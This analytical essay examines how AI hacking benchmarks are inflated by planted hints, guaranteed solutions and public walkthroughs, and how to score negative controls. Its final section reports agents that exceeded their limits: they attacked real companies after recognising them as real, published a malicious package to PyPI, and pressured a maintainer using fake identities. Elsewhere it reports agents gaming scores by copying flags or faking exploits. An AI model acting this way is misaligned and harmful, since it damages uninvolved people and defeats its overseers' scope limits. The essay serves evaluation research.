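ZeroPath removed hints from XBOW's applications before using them to compare code scanners. It deleted the descriptions, renamed files that gave away the vulnerability and removed some of the obvious names in the code. It admits that some hints remained, including web addresses such as "/xss" and "/sqli", which name common attacks. ZeroPath published no before-and-after scores, so its work doesn't show how much the hints affected the results.

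However, for 25 challenges, ZeroPath also made a second version that repaired the vulnerability but kept the suggestive names. A scanner that relied on the names alone would report a vulnerability in the repaired version too. ZeroPath says that its scanner rarely did so, and concludes that the names did not mislead it. This is reasonable evidence, though from a company assessing its own product, that the scanner does not report a flaw just because a name suggests one. But the scanner could still use the names to decide where to look and then check the code properly. It would then raise few false alarms, but removing the names could lower its score.

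Scores on another cleaned version of the XBOW set can mislead when compared with scores on the original. *Benchmark results*, a page about the AI hacking tool Shannon, reports success on 96.15 per cent of challenges after the removal of hints, while leading agents and human experts had earlier scored around 85 per cent on the original set. Shannon had the applications' full source code and the others did not, so the difference does not show the effect of removing hints. The page itself warns against comparing the figures.

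### Separating hints from memory

The name of a published machine can hint at its vulnerability, as "Shocker" hints at Shellshock, but it may also prompt the model to recall walkthroughs from its training data. If testers replace the name with "Machine 17" and the success rate falls, they cannot tell whether the agent needed the hint or the recalled walkthroughs. Recall is a serious possibility, since *CTFusion* found that agents succeeded in 35 of 360 attempts on an older benchmark, down from 49, after researchers told them not to use prior knowledge of the challenges.

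Testers could separate the effect of recognising a machine's name from the effect of the hint it gives by adding a version with a new name that gives the same hint. For Blue, this might be "Eternal". Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 per cent of runs with the original name, 60 per cent with the new name and 45 per cent with a neutral one. The 10-point drop would be due to the agent no longer recognising the name, and the further 15-point drop would be due to the loss of the hint. Testers would need about 170 independent runs of each version to distinguish 60 from 45 per cent reliably.

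Testers who rename a machine need a new name that hints at the vulnerability as strongly as the old one. They could check this by asking people who do not know the machine to guess the vulnerability from each name. They would also have to change the name everywhere it appears on the target, since many machines use it as their network name. Even then, a model might recognise the machine from its web pages. A second set of newly written machines without walkthroughs would avoid this problem, because any difference in results between helpful and neutral names could not come from memory.

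No published study appears to have tested how the names of machines or challenges affect agents' results. The renaming experiments changed names inside programs, and *BountyBench* added information about real vulnerabilities. Both suggest that a name can matter a great deal when an agent has a lot to search, but testers can't use either to work out how much to subtract from a Hack The Box score.

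Hosted machines make the full experiment difficult. As Happe and Cito note, platforms such as Hack The Box do not publish build instructions for their machines, so outside researchers cannot rebuild one without its clues. Researchers can still withhold the machine's name from the agent, which takes no effort, or use downloadable machines that they can edit.

### Informative names in live networks

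Live networks contain other informative text besides descriptive server names. Many services send their name and version when someone connects, and an attacker can look up known vulnerabilities in that version. Internal documents may contain login instructions.

Jerry shows how close such text can be to a planted clue. If a visitor fails to log in to Tomcat's management page, the standard error page explains how to set up an account and gives a sample user name and password. Tomcat's developers wrote that text to help administrators, but Jerry's author configured the machine so that the sample user name and password work. An administrator who copied the example unchanged would create the same vulnerability on a real company's server.

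In a live network, administrators and developers write names and messages for their colleagues and users, not to lead an intruder to a flaw. ZeroPath observes that programmers sometimes use security-related names because they are adding a protection, so a name that looks promising to an attacker may mark one of the safer parts of the program.

Suppose a company has 500 web addresses, 15 of which have a serious vulnerability. Twenty-five of the addresses contain the word "old" or "test", and five of those are vulnerable. It makes sense for an agent to try these first, since 20 per cent of them are vulnerable, compared with 3 per cent overall. But four out of five are not, so the persistence that works on a practice machine would mostly be wasted here. An agent that expects planted clues may also mistake an outsider's system for part of the exercise.

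## The guarantee that a solution exists

The solvability guarantee, a player's knowledge that at least one way in exists, is separate from the intended path. Metasploitable 2 can certainly be broken into, but in many ways, so a player can't infer the route from the guarantee. A challenge can also have an intended path but no solution, for example after a software update has fixed the vulnerability its author relied on.

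Testers usually let the agent know that a solution exists. The prompt that Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce instructs the agent to find hidden flags, which implies that some exist. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, call this a "presumption of guilt" because the agent knows from the start that the target is vulnerable.

Because a solution is guaranteed to exist, persistence is worthwhile for an agent with enough skill and budget. Each lead the agent rules out also makes the remaining ones more likely to work.

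### Ten services

In an illustrative case, a practice machine runs ten services, exactly one of which is flawed, and the agent's checks never miss a flaw or report one that isn't there. After the agent has cleared nine services, the tenth is flawed with probability 1.

A host in a live network also runs ten services, but there is only a 30 per cent chance that it has a flaw at all. If it has one, the flaw is equally likely to be in any service, so each service starts at 3 per cent. Once the agent has cleared nine, either the flaw is in the tenth (0.03) or there is none (0.70). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the tenth is flawed is:

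0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70) = 0.041, or about 4 per cent

| Services cleared | Practice machine: chance that the next service is flawed | Live host: chance that the next service is flawed | Live host: chance that any flaw remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.0% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 9 | 100% | 4.1% | 4% |

On the practice machine, the agent should now spend its whole remaining budget on the tenth service, even if that means writing an exploit from scratch. On the live host, the nine clean results are mostly evidence that the host is safe, and a 4 per cent chance rarely justifies so much work. One more quick check is reasonable, since it is slightly more promising than the first one was, but the agent should then leave the host.

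Real checks sometimes miss flaws, which makes the difference larger. Suppose that checking a flawed service reveals the flaw only half the time, and that the agent has checked all ten services and found nothing. The practice machine still certainly has a flaw, so a second pass has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the same as the first. On the live host, the chance falls from 15 per cent on the first pass to about 9 per cent on the second and about 5 per cent on the third. A first pass on a similar, unexamined host takes the same effort and has a 15 per cent chance of finding a flaw. The agent should therefore keep searching the practice machine but leave the live host after one pass, and return only when it has no fresh hosts left.

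### How far persistence pays

Extra time does little for an agent that lacks the skill, even when a solution certainly exists. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, built AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 real vulnerabilities in which an application breaks its own rules, for example by letting one user create a login token for another. People validated a working exploit for every task. The best agent succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts when limited to 20 minutes and $5 for each. The researchers then gave eight systems a larger budget on a set of difficult tasks, and only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded. Of those 160 attempts, 21 were blocked, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra, but the success rate is below 6 per cent even without them. Returns also dropped sharply after 20 minutes.

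Some agents make the opposite mistake and stop too soon. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find and repair vulnerabilities, describes agents that gave up after a few failed hypotheses, often when the description of the vulnerability was vague, even though they were guaranteed that one existed. The Bayesian argument therefore shows what a rational player would gain from the guarantee, which may differ from what current agents gain. A direct test of the guarantee's effect would run the same agent on the same vulnerable machine with two prompts, one of which warns that there may be nothing to find.

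### Harmless hosts among vulnerable ones

PACEbench was an early attempt to remove the guarantee from individual hosts. In its simplest tasks, the agent attacks one host with one publicly known vulnerability. In seven "blended" tasks, several services run at once and the agent does not know how many are vulnerable. Two of these include up-to-date installations of the code-hosting software Gitea and the website software WordPress as harmless services. The agent had up to five attempts at each task.

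Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models, scored 41 per cent on single hosts and 26 per cent on the blended tasks. GPT-5-mini fell from 35 to 26 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 29 to 21 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the harmless services, but their data do not support this. The blended scores are consistent with 19 flags in total, only four of which were in the two tasks with harmless services. Their example is a vulnerability that several models exploited on a single host but none exploited in a blended task, yet all three services in that task were vulnerable.

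The results show that agents did worse with several targets than with one. The step limit may be part of the reason, since agents had 80 steps for a single host and 150 for a blended task with three or more services. PACEbench also has a much better comparison. Two of its tasks have the same three vulnerable services, and one of these tasks adds two harmless ones, Gitea and WordPress. Testers who ran both tasks many times, with a step limit high enough not to matter, could measure how much the harmless services reduce an agent's performance.

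PACEbench counts only captured flags, so an agent gets no credit for correctly leaving Gitea alone. Many of the models also invented flags, which the scoring system rejected without penalty.

### Patched versions and impossible tasks

When developers fix a vulnerability, they create a pair of nearly identical targets, one vulnerable and one patched. CyberGym, a benchmark of more than a thousand tasks, uses such pairs for scoring. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that the agent's input must crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one. AnonVul also uses patched versions, to check that a harmless action does not trigger its scoring. In both cases, the agent still knows that its target has a flaw.

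Even this limited use of patched versions exposes many false successes. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) re-examined exploits that AI systems had produced to confirm known vulnerabilities. Of 30 cases with a verdict, 20 failed the check against the patched version. One exploit was supposed to trigger a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL with a malformed message, but it called one of the library's functions with an empty value, which crashes any version. The exploit's code included a comment that the call was there to "simulate vulnerability".

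*Patch2Vuln* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent can recognise that there is nothing to find. Its agent compares two versions of a Linux package and tries to work out which vulnerability the update fixed. Besides 20 security updates, the researchers included five updates with no security fix. In two of these the program had not changed, while the update to the image software WebP changed 727 functions. The agent answered "unknown" all five times. It found the right part of the code in 10 of the 20 security updates, so it was not answering "unknown" to everything. With only five cases, though, an agent that raised a false alarm 40 per cent of the time would still have about an 8 per cent chance of passing them all.

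Outside hacking, researchers also give agents tasks that nobody can complete. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which studies agents that set up software projects, explains that such tasks are useful because any success the agent reports must come from a shortcut. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks of this kind. FeasiGen removes a tool that the task requires and measures how often the agent carries on regardless. HopRefusalBench distinguishes agents that decide to stop from those that run out of budget. These designs would carry over to hacking, but the measured rates would not, because the tasks involve searching, shopping and ordinary computer work.

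### How often agents report flaws that are not there

Wiz Research and Irregular observed that an agent with no flag to confirm success tends to overclaim. On a target with a guaranteed flaw, a suspicious sign is quite likely to be a real vulnerability. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) explains why this changes when flaws are rare. If a medical test is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, argues that vulnerabilities are similarly rare.

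AWS's *The state of AI for security* gives error rates for recent models. Its Deception Benchmark has 9,695 scored pieces of code, about half of them vulnerable and half safe. The safe ones look risky, but a protection in the code or its surroundings blocks the attack. Twelve models classified each piece in a single answer, without running anything, using both a plain prompt and one that asked for proof of an exploit.

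| Model | Prompt | Safe code flagged as vulnerable | Vulnerabilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Plain | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Plain | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |

With the plain prompt, every model flagged at least 41 per cent of the safe code as vulnerable. Asking for proof reduced false alarms but made the models miss more real vulnerabilities. These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary code, because AWS dropped samples that models classified easily. An agent that can test its suspicions should also do better than a model that only reads the code.

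The proportion of alarms that are correct depends as much on the share of vulnerable code as on the error rates. On the benchmark, about 70 per cent of Claude Opus 5's alarms with the plain prompt are correct. If only 3 per cent of the code were vulnerable, as with the services on the live host above, only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

Agents that run commands can still report false findings. Dolan-Gavitt shows an agent that seemed to have stolen a server's password file but, because of a misplaced quotation mark, had read the one on its own machine. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured false findings on a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 hosts. Ten professionals and several agents attacked the networks with permission.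 The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran in two versions, one using a mixture of models.

| Tester | Findings reported | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% |

The figure for the professionals is calculated from their individual results. Together, the agents reported 41 findings, of which 27 (66 per cent) were valid. In one false finding, ARTEMIS tried a default password, received a response code that means "OK", and reported a successful login, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. The models are from 2025 and the samples are small, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a 2026 agent would perform.

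False findings can also build up as an agent keeps running. The security company Ethiack tests agents on three applications with 108 known vulnerabilities and no flags. According to its *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*, Claude Code's false findings on one application rose quickly in the second half of the run. Repeating runs had mixed effects. Another agent, PentAGI, found mostly the same real vulnerabilities each time, and when Ethiack combined three of its runs, the extra false findings outweighed the gain. Ethiack's explanation is that once an agent has found what it can, most of what it reports afterwards will be wrong. Ethiack sells a competing agent, but this explanation fits the ten-service example.

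All such rates depend on someone knowing the right answer. *From Controlled to the Wild*, the paper behind Ethiack's test, warns that a finding missing from the list of known vulnerabilities may be a real one the annotators overlooked. Checking findings by hand is slow. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. An automated filter kept the half that a remote attacker could control, and people then had to install the applications, learn what each was supposed to do and try the attacks.

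### Building a negative control

A negative control is a target on which the correct result is to find nothing. DVWA already provides one in its "impossible" level, the secured version of each page. A tester could give an agent the SQL injection page at the low level in half of the runs and at the impossible level in the other half. The instructions for every run would ask for either a working attack or a report that the agent found none.

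The tester would first have to lock the security setting, hide the level's name and block the source viewer, because an agent could otherwise switch to the low level and attack that instead. The test should also cover only the one page, since DVWA deliberately contains undocumented vulnerabilities elsewhere. Models may still recognise the secured page from DVWA's public code, so a pair of newly written pages would be a stronger test.

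A control also has to work normally. If the database behind the page is down, every attack fails and the page looks secure. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which retests security fixes in software for building agents, checks for this by sending a legitimate request first. If that request fails, the result is "inconclusive". Otherwise, the result is either a violation or "no violation observed", a phrase chosen because the test does not prove that no attack exists.

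The same caution applies to patched software. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), an agent called PAGENT generated inputs to crash vulnerable programs, but some of them also crashed the patched versions, either because the patch was incomplete or because the agent had found another flaw. Testers should therefore investigate any apparent break-in on a control before calling it a false finding.

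Testers need 29 independent controls with no false alarms to be 95 per cent confident that an agent's false-alarm rate is below 10 per cent. They should also vary the share of targets that are safe and not tell the agent what it is, because an agent that expects half the targets to be vulnerable could adjust its guesses to match.

Testers can also use flags without guaranteeing that a solution exists. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues at XBOW planted random strings in real web applications, in places that no outsider should be able to reach, without knowing whether a way in existed. An agent that returned the string had found a real vulnerability, unless the application was designed to give outsiders that access, as some home file servers are. This and other automatic checks led to 174 vulnerability reports. When an agent gives up, however, testers can't tell from this method whether it missed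 a vulnerability or there was none to find.

### Scoring a report of nothing found

Ordinary flag scoring gives zero both to an agent that correctly reports that a target is safe and to one that fails on a vulnerable target. A test with negative controls therefore needs more scoring categories.

| What the agent does | On a vulnerable target | On a negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Proves a break-in | Correct | Review: a new flaw or a fault in the test |
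| Claims a flaw without proof | No credit until someone confirms it | False finding |
| Reports nothing, with a record of its checks | Missed flaw | Correct |
| Runs out of time or budget | Unfinished | Unfinished |

Simple accuracy is a poor summary of these outcomes, because if half the targets are safe, an agent that always reports nothing is right half the time. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of general-purpose agents, pairs each task the agent should carry out with a version in which it should hold back. A hacking test could do the same and give credit only when the agent breaks into the vulnerable version and reports nothing on the safe one. An agent that always gives the same answer would then score zero. One that finds 80 per cent of flaws and raises false alarms on 30 per cent of safe targets would score about 56 per cent if its errors on the two versions are independent.

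An agent that reports finding nothing should also earn credit only if it searched properly. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that scheduled 245 specialised agents against a practice website known to be vulnerable to SQL injection. The system confirmed no findings because the runs ended before any agent had produced the evidence its checker required. On a website whose flaws nobody knew, that result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the site was secure. Testers can guard against this mistake by requiring a record of the services the agent examined and the attacks it tried, and comparing that record with a list drawn up beforehand.

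### An attacker with many targets

It is sometimes realistic to assume that at least one target can be compromised. An attacker who will take any victim can try many hosts and pick the weakest. If each host independently has a 30 per cent chance of a flaw, the probability that at least one of ten hosts has one is 97 per cent. Even at 3 per cent per host, the probability is 95 per cent across 100 hosts. Hosts in one organisation often share settings, so the probability within it may be lower, but an attacker can also choose among organisations. Wiz Research and Irregular measured cost per success because attackers can often retry without consequence and need to succeed only occasionally.

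The results from the university network support the argument. All ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability there in only about ten hours each. However, they had student accounts, and IT staff who knew about the test approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. An uninvited attacker would have had a harder time and would have risked discovery with each failed attempt.

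Choosing among targets also costs money. In the earlier example with imperfect checks, a pass over the guaranteed machine succeeds half the time, so the agent needs two passes on average. A pass over a fresh live host succeeds 15 per cent of the time, so the agent needs about 6.7. An attacker who can choose among live hosts still gets in, but spends a little over three times as much on average. Even if some host will fall, the agent doesn't know which one, so it has to recognise when to abandon a host, a skill that guaranteed targets never test.

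Whether the guarantee inflates a score therefore depends on what the score is used to assess. If the concern is a criminal group that will rob any company, a score from vulnerable machines mainly needs a correction for cost. But if a bank wants to know whether an agent could break into its payment server, the score shows only what would happen if the server had a flaw like those in the test.

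## Published walkthroughs

People write walkthroughs mainly to teach. A student who is stuck can read as far as the difficult step and then continue alone. Writers also build a reputation, since a clear account of a hard machine helps when applying for a job. Hack The Box asks players not to share solutions while a machine is active, so walkthroughs tend to appear when it retires. After jeopardy events, players often publish the vulnerability, the tools they used, the dead ends and the final steps to the flag, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*. Knowing the dead ends also helps an agent avoid approaches that don't work.

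### How walkthroughs reach an agent

Language models train on huge amounts of public text, which probably includes many walkthroughs. Some developers also deliberately train models on walkthroughs. The survey describes how Qwen3-32B's average score on three CTF benchmarks rose by 13.1 percentage points after training on write-ups.

An agent with internet access can also search for a walkthrough during the run.

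Finally, testers copy steps from walkthroughs into the test. For *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) divided 13 Hack The Box and VulnHub machines into 182 sub-tasks this way. Three certified penetration testers then attacked the machines independently and wrote their own walkthroughs, and the researchers adjusted the list because some machines had several solutions. Testers can show such steps to the agent as guidance or use them only for scoring. Even when the steps are used only for scoring, a model that remembers the walkthrough will tend to follow the ones that earn credit, so partial scores don't protect against recall.

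### Flags, paths and techniques

An agent can learn a flag, a path or a technique from a walkthrough. The examples below come from Help, the Hack The Box machine with the vulnerable help-desk software.

| What the agent remembers | Example | Works after the flag changes | Works on an unfamiliar machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag | The string in the administrator's file | No | No |
| The path | Upload a file to the help-desk software, then exploit the kernel | Yes | No |
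| A technique | How to test whether an upload form accepts a program | Yes | Yes, if the machine has a similar flaw |

Paths and techniques overlap. One version of the help-desk software lets users upload files without logging in, and knowing this is useful on any server that runs that version, but knowing that this flaw is the way into the machine Help, and that the next step is to exploit the kernel, is useful only on Help.

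Zhuo and colleagues measured how much write-ups help models when the flags are removed. They collected 8,361 write-ups, found matches for 150 of their 658 challenges and removed the flags. Six models attempted the challenges with and without the matching write-ups in their instructions. With the write-ups, the average number solved rose from 168 to 217. If the whole increase came from the 150 challenges with write-ups, the success rate on those rose by about 33 percentage points.

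A model probably recalls a walkthrough less exactly than it can read one, so recall may help less than the hints did. But in the runs without hints, the models may have recalled some of the write-ups, in which case the experiment understates how much a known path helps.

### Live competitions and a reused benchmark

*CTFusion* tested agents on competitions still in progress, when no write-ups existed, and on a benchmark made from old challenges. It entered two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, in five online events in July and August 2025, each running on three models. All the agents shared one team account to avoid filling the scoreboard with extra teams. A program between them and the competition server forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge and kept the agents independent by hiding each one's successes from the others.

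The older challenges were 180 of the 210 in NYU CTF Bench, which draws on events from 2017 to 2023. In both settings, an agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

| Model | Agent | Live events | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
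| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination did about two to three times as well on the old challenges as on the live ones. The models' training data ended in early 2025 at the latest, before any of the live events, whereas write-ups for many of the old challenges had been public for years. The models ranked in the same order in both settings, but three models would do so by chance one time in six. Each combination also solved only 9 to 17 of the 176 live challenges.

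The researchers matched difficulty only roughly. They compared the weights CTFtime gives to events, which are based on participation, results and community votes. The live events had an average weight of 39.6 and the benchmark's events 31.6, which suggests that the live challenges were harder. Two live events, UIUCTF at 69 and SekaiCTF at 55, account for the difference, while the other three were close to 25. A comparison using only those three would be fairer, although a weight applies to a whole event and is a poor measure of any one challenge's difficulty.

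Zhuo and colleagues' classification of benchmarks also suggests that the live set was harder. They class NYU CTF Bench as university level and Cybench, which took its tasks from SekaiCTF and three other competitions, as professional level. If the live challenges were harder, walkthroughs account for less than the full 8-point gap. *CTFusion* acknowledges that it cannot separate difficulty from contamination (test material in a model's training data).

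Its experiment with the instruction not to use prior knowledge avoids this problem because the challenges stayed the same. Successes fell from 49 to 35, but if the attempts are independent, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The instruction also told the agent to rely only on its own reasoning, which may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. It is also unclear whether a model can ignore what it remembers when told to.

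### Web search during the run

Search had a larger effect. Giving D-CIPHER a web search tool raised its success rate on NYU CTF Bench from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent, or 62 more solved challenges across the three models. The logs contained 71 cases of what *CTFusion* calls cheating. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a write-up. Copying could therefore explain the whole gain. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains all the answers, and had it print the flag.

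The new instructions made such behaviour more likely by requiring the agent's plan to start with a web search, and the example plan told it to research "techniques and solutions". The researchers argue that human players also begin by searching, which is true, but players in a live event can't find solutions to that event's challenges. The 24 per cent shows how far search can inflate a score when the answers are public, but not how often an agent would look for them without being told to search.

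Searching for a technique is different from searching for a walkthrough. In the challenge *target_practice*, the agent looked up general tutorials on attacking programs, then found a function in the target that prints the flag and made the program jump to it. D-CIPHER also solved this challenge without web search, so the tutorials were not essential.

### Why an audit of flags can miss a remembered path

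In contrast, Milner and colleagues' audit found only 17 flags that were recalled or looked up, and 151 that were exposed on the target. This does not contradict *CTFusion*, because although both studies used D-CIPHER, Milner and colleagues ran it in its default configuration, without the instruction to search first.

More importantly, their audit traces where the flag came from, not where the idea for the attack came from. An agent that remembers the path from a walkthrough still runs a real exploit before it reads the flag on the target, so its run counts as an executed attack. Some of the 770 executed attacks may have followed remembered walkthroughs, and the audit can't show how many. *CTFusion*'s comparison would reflect the benefit of a remembered path, but can't separate it from any difference in difficulty.

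In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of PentestGPT on the old practice machines Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll. The newer version, running Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in all 17 valid runs. All three machines have public walkthroughs, and the instructions named each machine, which could have prompted the model to recall the walkthroughs. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that even the full transcripts cannot show whether a successful step came from reasoning or from memory.

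They also ran Claude Opus 5 three times on Enigma, an active Hack The Box machine, and it never gained a foothold. Enigma requires a much longer chain of steps, and the model and its limits were different, so the contrast may not be due to walkthroughs.

A public walkthrough does not guarantee that a model will recall the solution. The older version of PentestGPT, running Kimi K2.5, failed both of its runs on Tr0ll. In one run, it found a file whose name is the password, but tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten rounds guessing passwords. In the other, it found part of a web address hidden in a program but mistook it for a memory location. Any walkthrough of Tr0ll would have to include both tricks, so Kimi either did not remember them or could not use what it remembered.

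Testers could check whether an agent is relying on a remembered walkthrough by changing the machine. For example, they could move Tr0ll's password from the file's name to its contents. An agent that still tried the name first would probably be following the walkthrough. The test would work best on odd steps like this one, since a capable agent could choose an ordinary step without having seen it before.

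### Defences and what they miss

An early defence was to ask the model whether it was familiar with each machine, as Deng and colleagues did in 2023. This may catch a model that recognises the machine's name, but the model's answer can be wrong. A model may also fail to recognise the name and still recall the next step when it sees the machine's login page.

Deng and colleagues also chose machines released after 2021, when the training data of OpenAI's models ended, though one of their additional tests, a picoCTF contest from 2021, did not meet this rule. A cut-off date gives better protection than the model's own answer, but only temporarily, because a machine that is too new for one model may be in the training data of the next. An agent that can search the web can also find published walkthroughs regardless of the cut-off date.

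PentestGPT also attempted ten active Hack The Box machines and solved five of them at least once, with 17 successes in 50 attempts, according to the paper's table. Even these machines' solutions were hardly secret, because between 1,209 and 8,684 users had already completed each machine and any of them could have shared the answer.

Some researchers apply the cut-off to individual vulnerabilities, using only those announced after the model's training data ended. Happe and Cito point out that research or a working exploit may have circulated before the announcement. The rule also excludes the older vulnerabilities that are common in corporate networks.

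Happe and Cito recommend canary strings as well as randomised identifiers. A canary is a unique string that testers put in a benchmark's files and documentation. If a model can reproduce it, the model has almost certainly trained on that material. Developers can also search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. But a player who writes a walkthrough has no reason to copy the canary, so the solution can enter the training data without it. A model may also have trained on the string without being able to repeat it.

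Live events protect against remembered flags and remembered paths if the organisers write new challenges and nobody leaks the solutions. Their main weakness is that testers can't repeat them. *CTFusion* could not run each combination often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals, and a model released after the event has to be tested on different challenges, which may be easier or harder. *CTFusion* also works with only one hosting platform, which it identified at 45 of the 192 online events listed on CTFtime between January and August 2025.

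With a private machine, testers can give successive models the same task. Lovelace and colleagues think future work most urgently needs a custom target without a public walkthrough. But outsiders can't check the result unless they get access to the machine, and each person who gets access could leak the solution. If the model runs on its developer's servers, everything the agent reads on the machine passes through those servers and could end up in later training data. The machine's author may also have reused a familiar sequence of steps learned from public walkthroughs.

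### What an intruder can read about a live network

Software makers publish advisories about vulnerabilities, and researchers often publish exploits for them. Real intruders look these up when attacking live networks, so testers have no reason to deduct credit when an agent does the same.

No public document explains how to get from a real organisation's website to its payment database. That route may depend on an employee who reuses a password and a server that accepts connections from the wrong machine. A penetration tester may have described part of it in a report, but the organisation will normally keep that report confidential and fix the problems it lists. A company that publishes an account of a break-in has usually closed the route first.

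If live networks almost never have complete walkthroughs, then walkthroughs inflate a test score by the share of targets that have a usable one, multiplied by the gain on those targets. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, 23 per cent of the challenges had a write-up and the gain on those was about 33 points, which raised the overall score by 7 points. Nearly all retired Hack The Box machines have walkthroughs, so the same gain there would inflate the score by about 33 points. This figure is only an illustration, because the models in the experiment were older and read the write-ups in their instructions instead of remembering them.

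Old walkthroughs can also teach an agent habits that work badly in live networks. Happe and Cito note that defenders concentrate on the best-known attacks and attackers then move to others, so a model trained on past material may learn methods that attackers no longer use.

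## Agents that treated real systems as part of an exercise

An agent that expects planted clues and a guaranteed solution can attack outside systems if its test environment is connected to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, then searched its test records for similar cases.

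Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs make up three incidents, each involving a different model and a different CTF challenge in environments run by Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

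An agent on an isolated practice network can safely assume that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. The prompt in these runs encouraged that assumption, even though the agent could also reach systems outside the exercise.

### How each agent chose a real target

In one challenge, which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted four times, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. In one run, described in a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag, then widened its search and found the real company. On a practice machine, a matching name is usually a clue from the author, and the agent treated it as one. It also took being able to reach the site from the exercise network as a sign that the site was in scope. In all four runs, the agent eventually recognised in its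 written reasoning that the site was real, but it continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

A document from the challenge's fictional company mentioned a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Anthropic is unsure whether the challenge's author intended this path but considers it plausible. If the author did, Mythos 5 read the clue correctly, and its only mistake was treating the real PyPI as part of the exercise.

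Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then talked itself out of this concern. It did not recognise the organisations that had certified the websites' identities, although they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. When automated security scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked credentials that the agent used to enter a security company's database.

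The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the agent reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens considering whether this internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and that neighbouring computers were targets for other competitors. It then broke into one company's system. When it later recognised that the company was real, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

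The September assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness stopped it. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it described as part of the exercise. The incident brought the total to seven runs.

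In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems after the intended target had resisted it or disappeared. A player who is stuck on a practice machine has usually missed something, so looking further makes sense. Once the target has disappeared, there may be no solution left to find, and looking further only takes the agent towards other people's computers. The exception is Mythos 5, which committed to its plan within the first 70 of nearly 1,900 actions.

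### The Institute's incident and the catalogue of justifications

AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had given agents internet access so they could download tools. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

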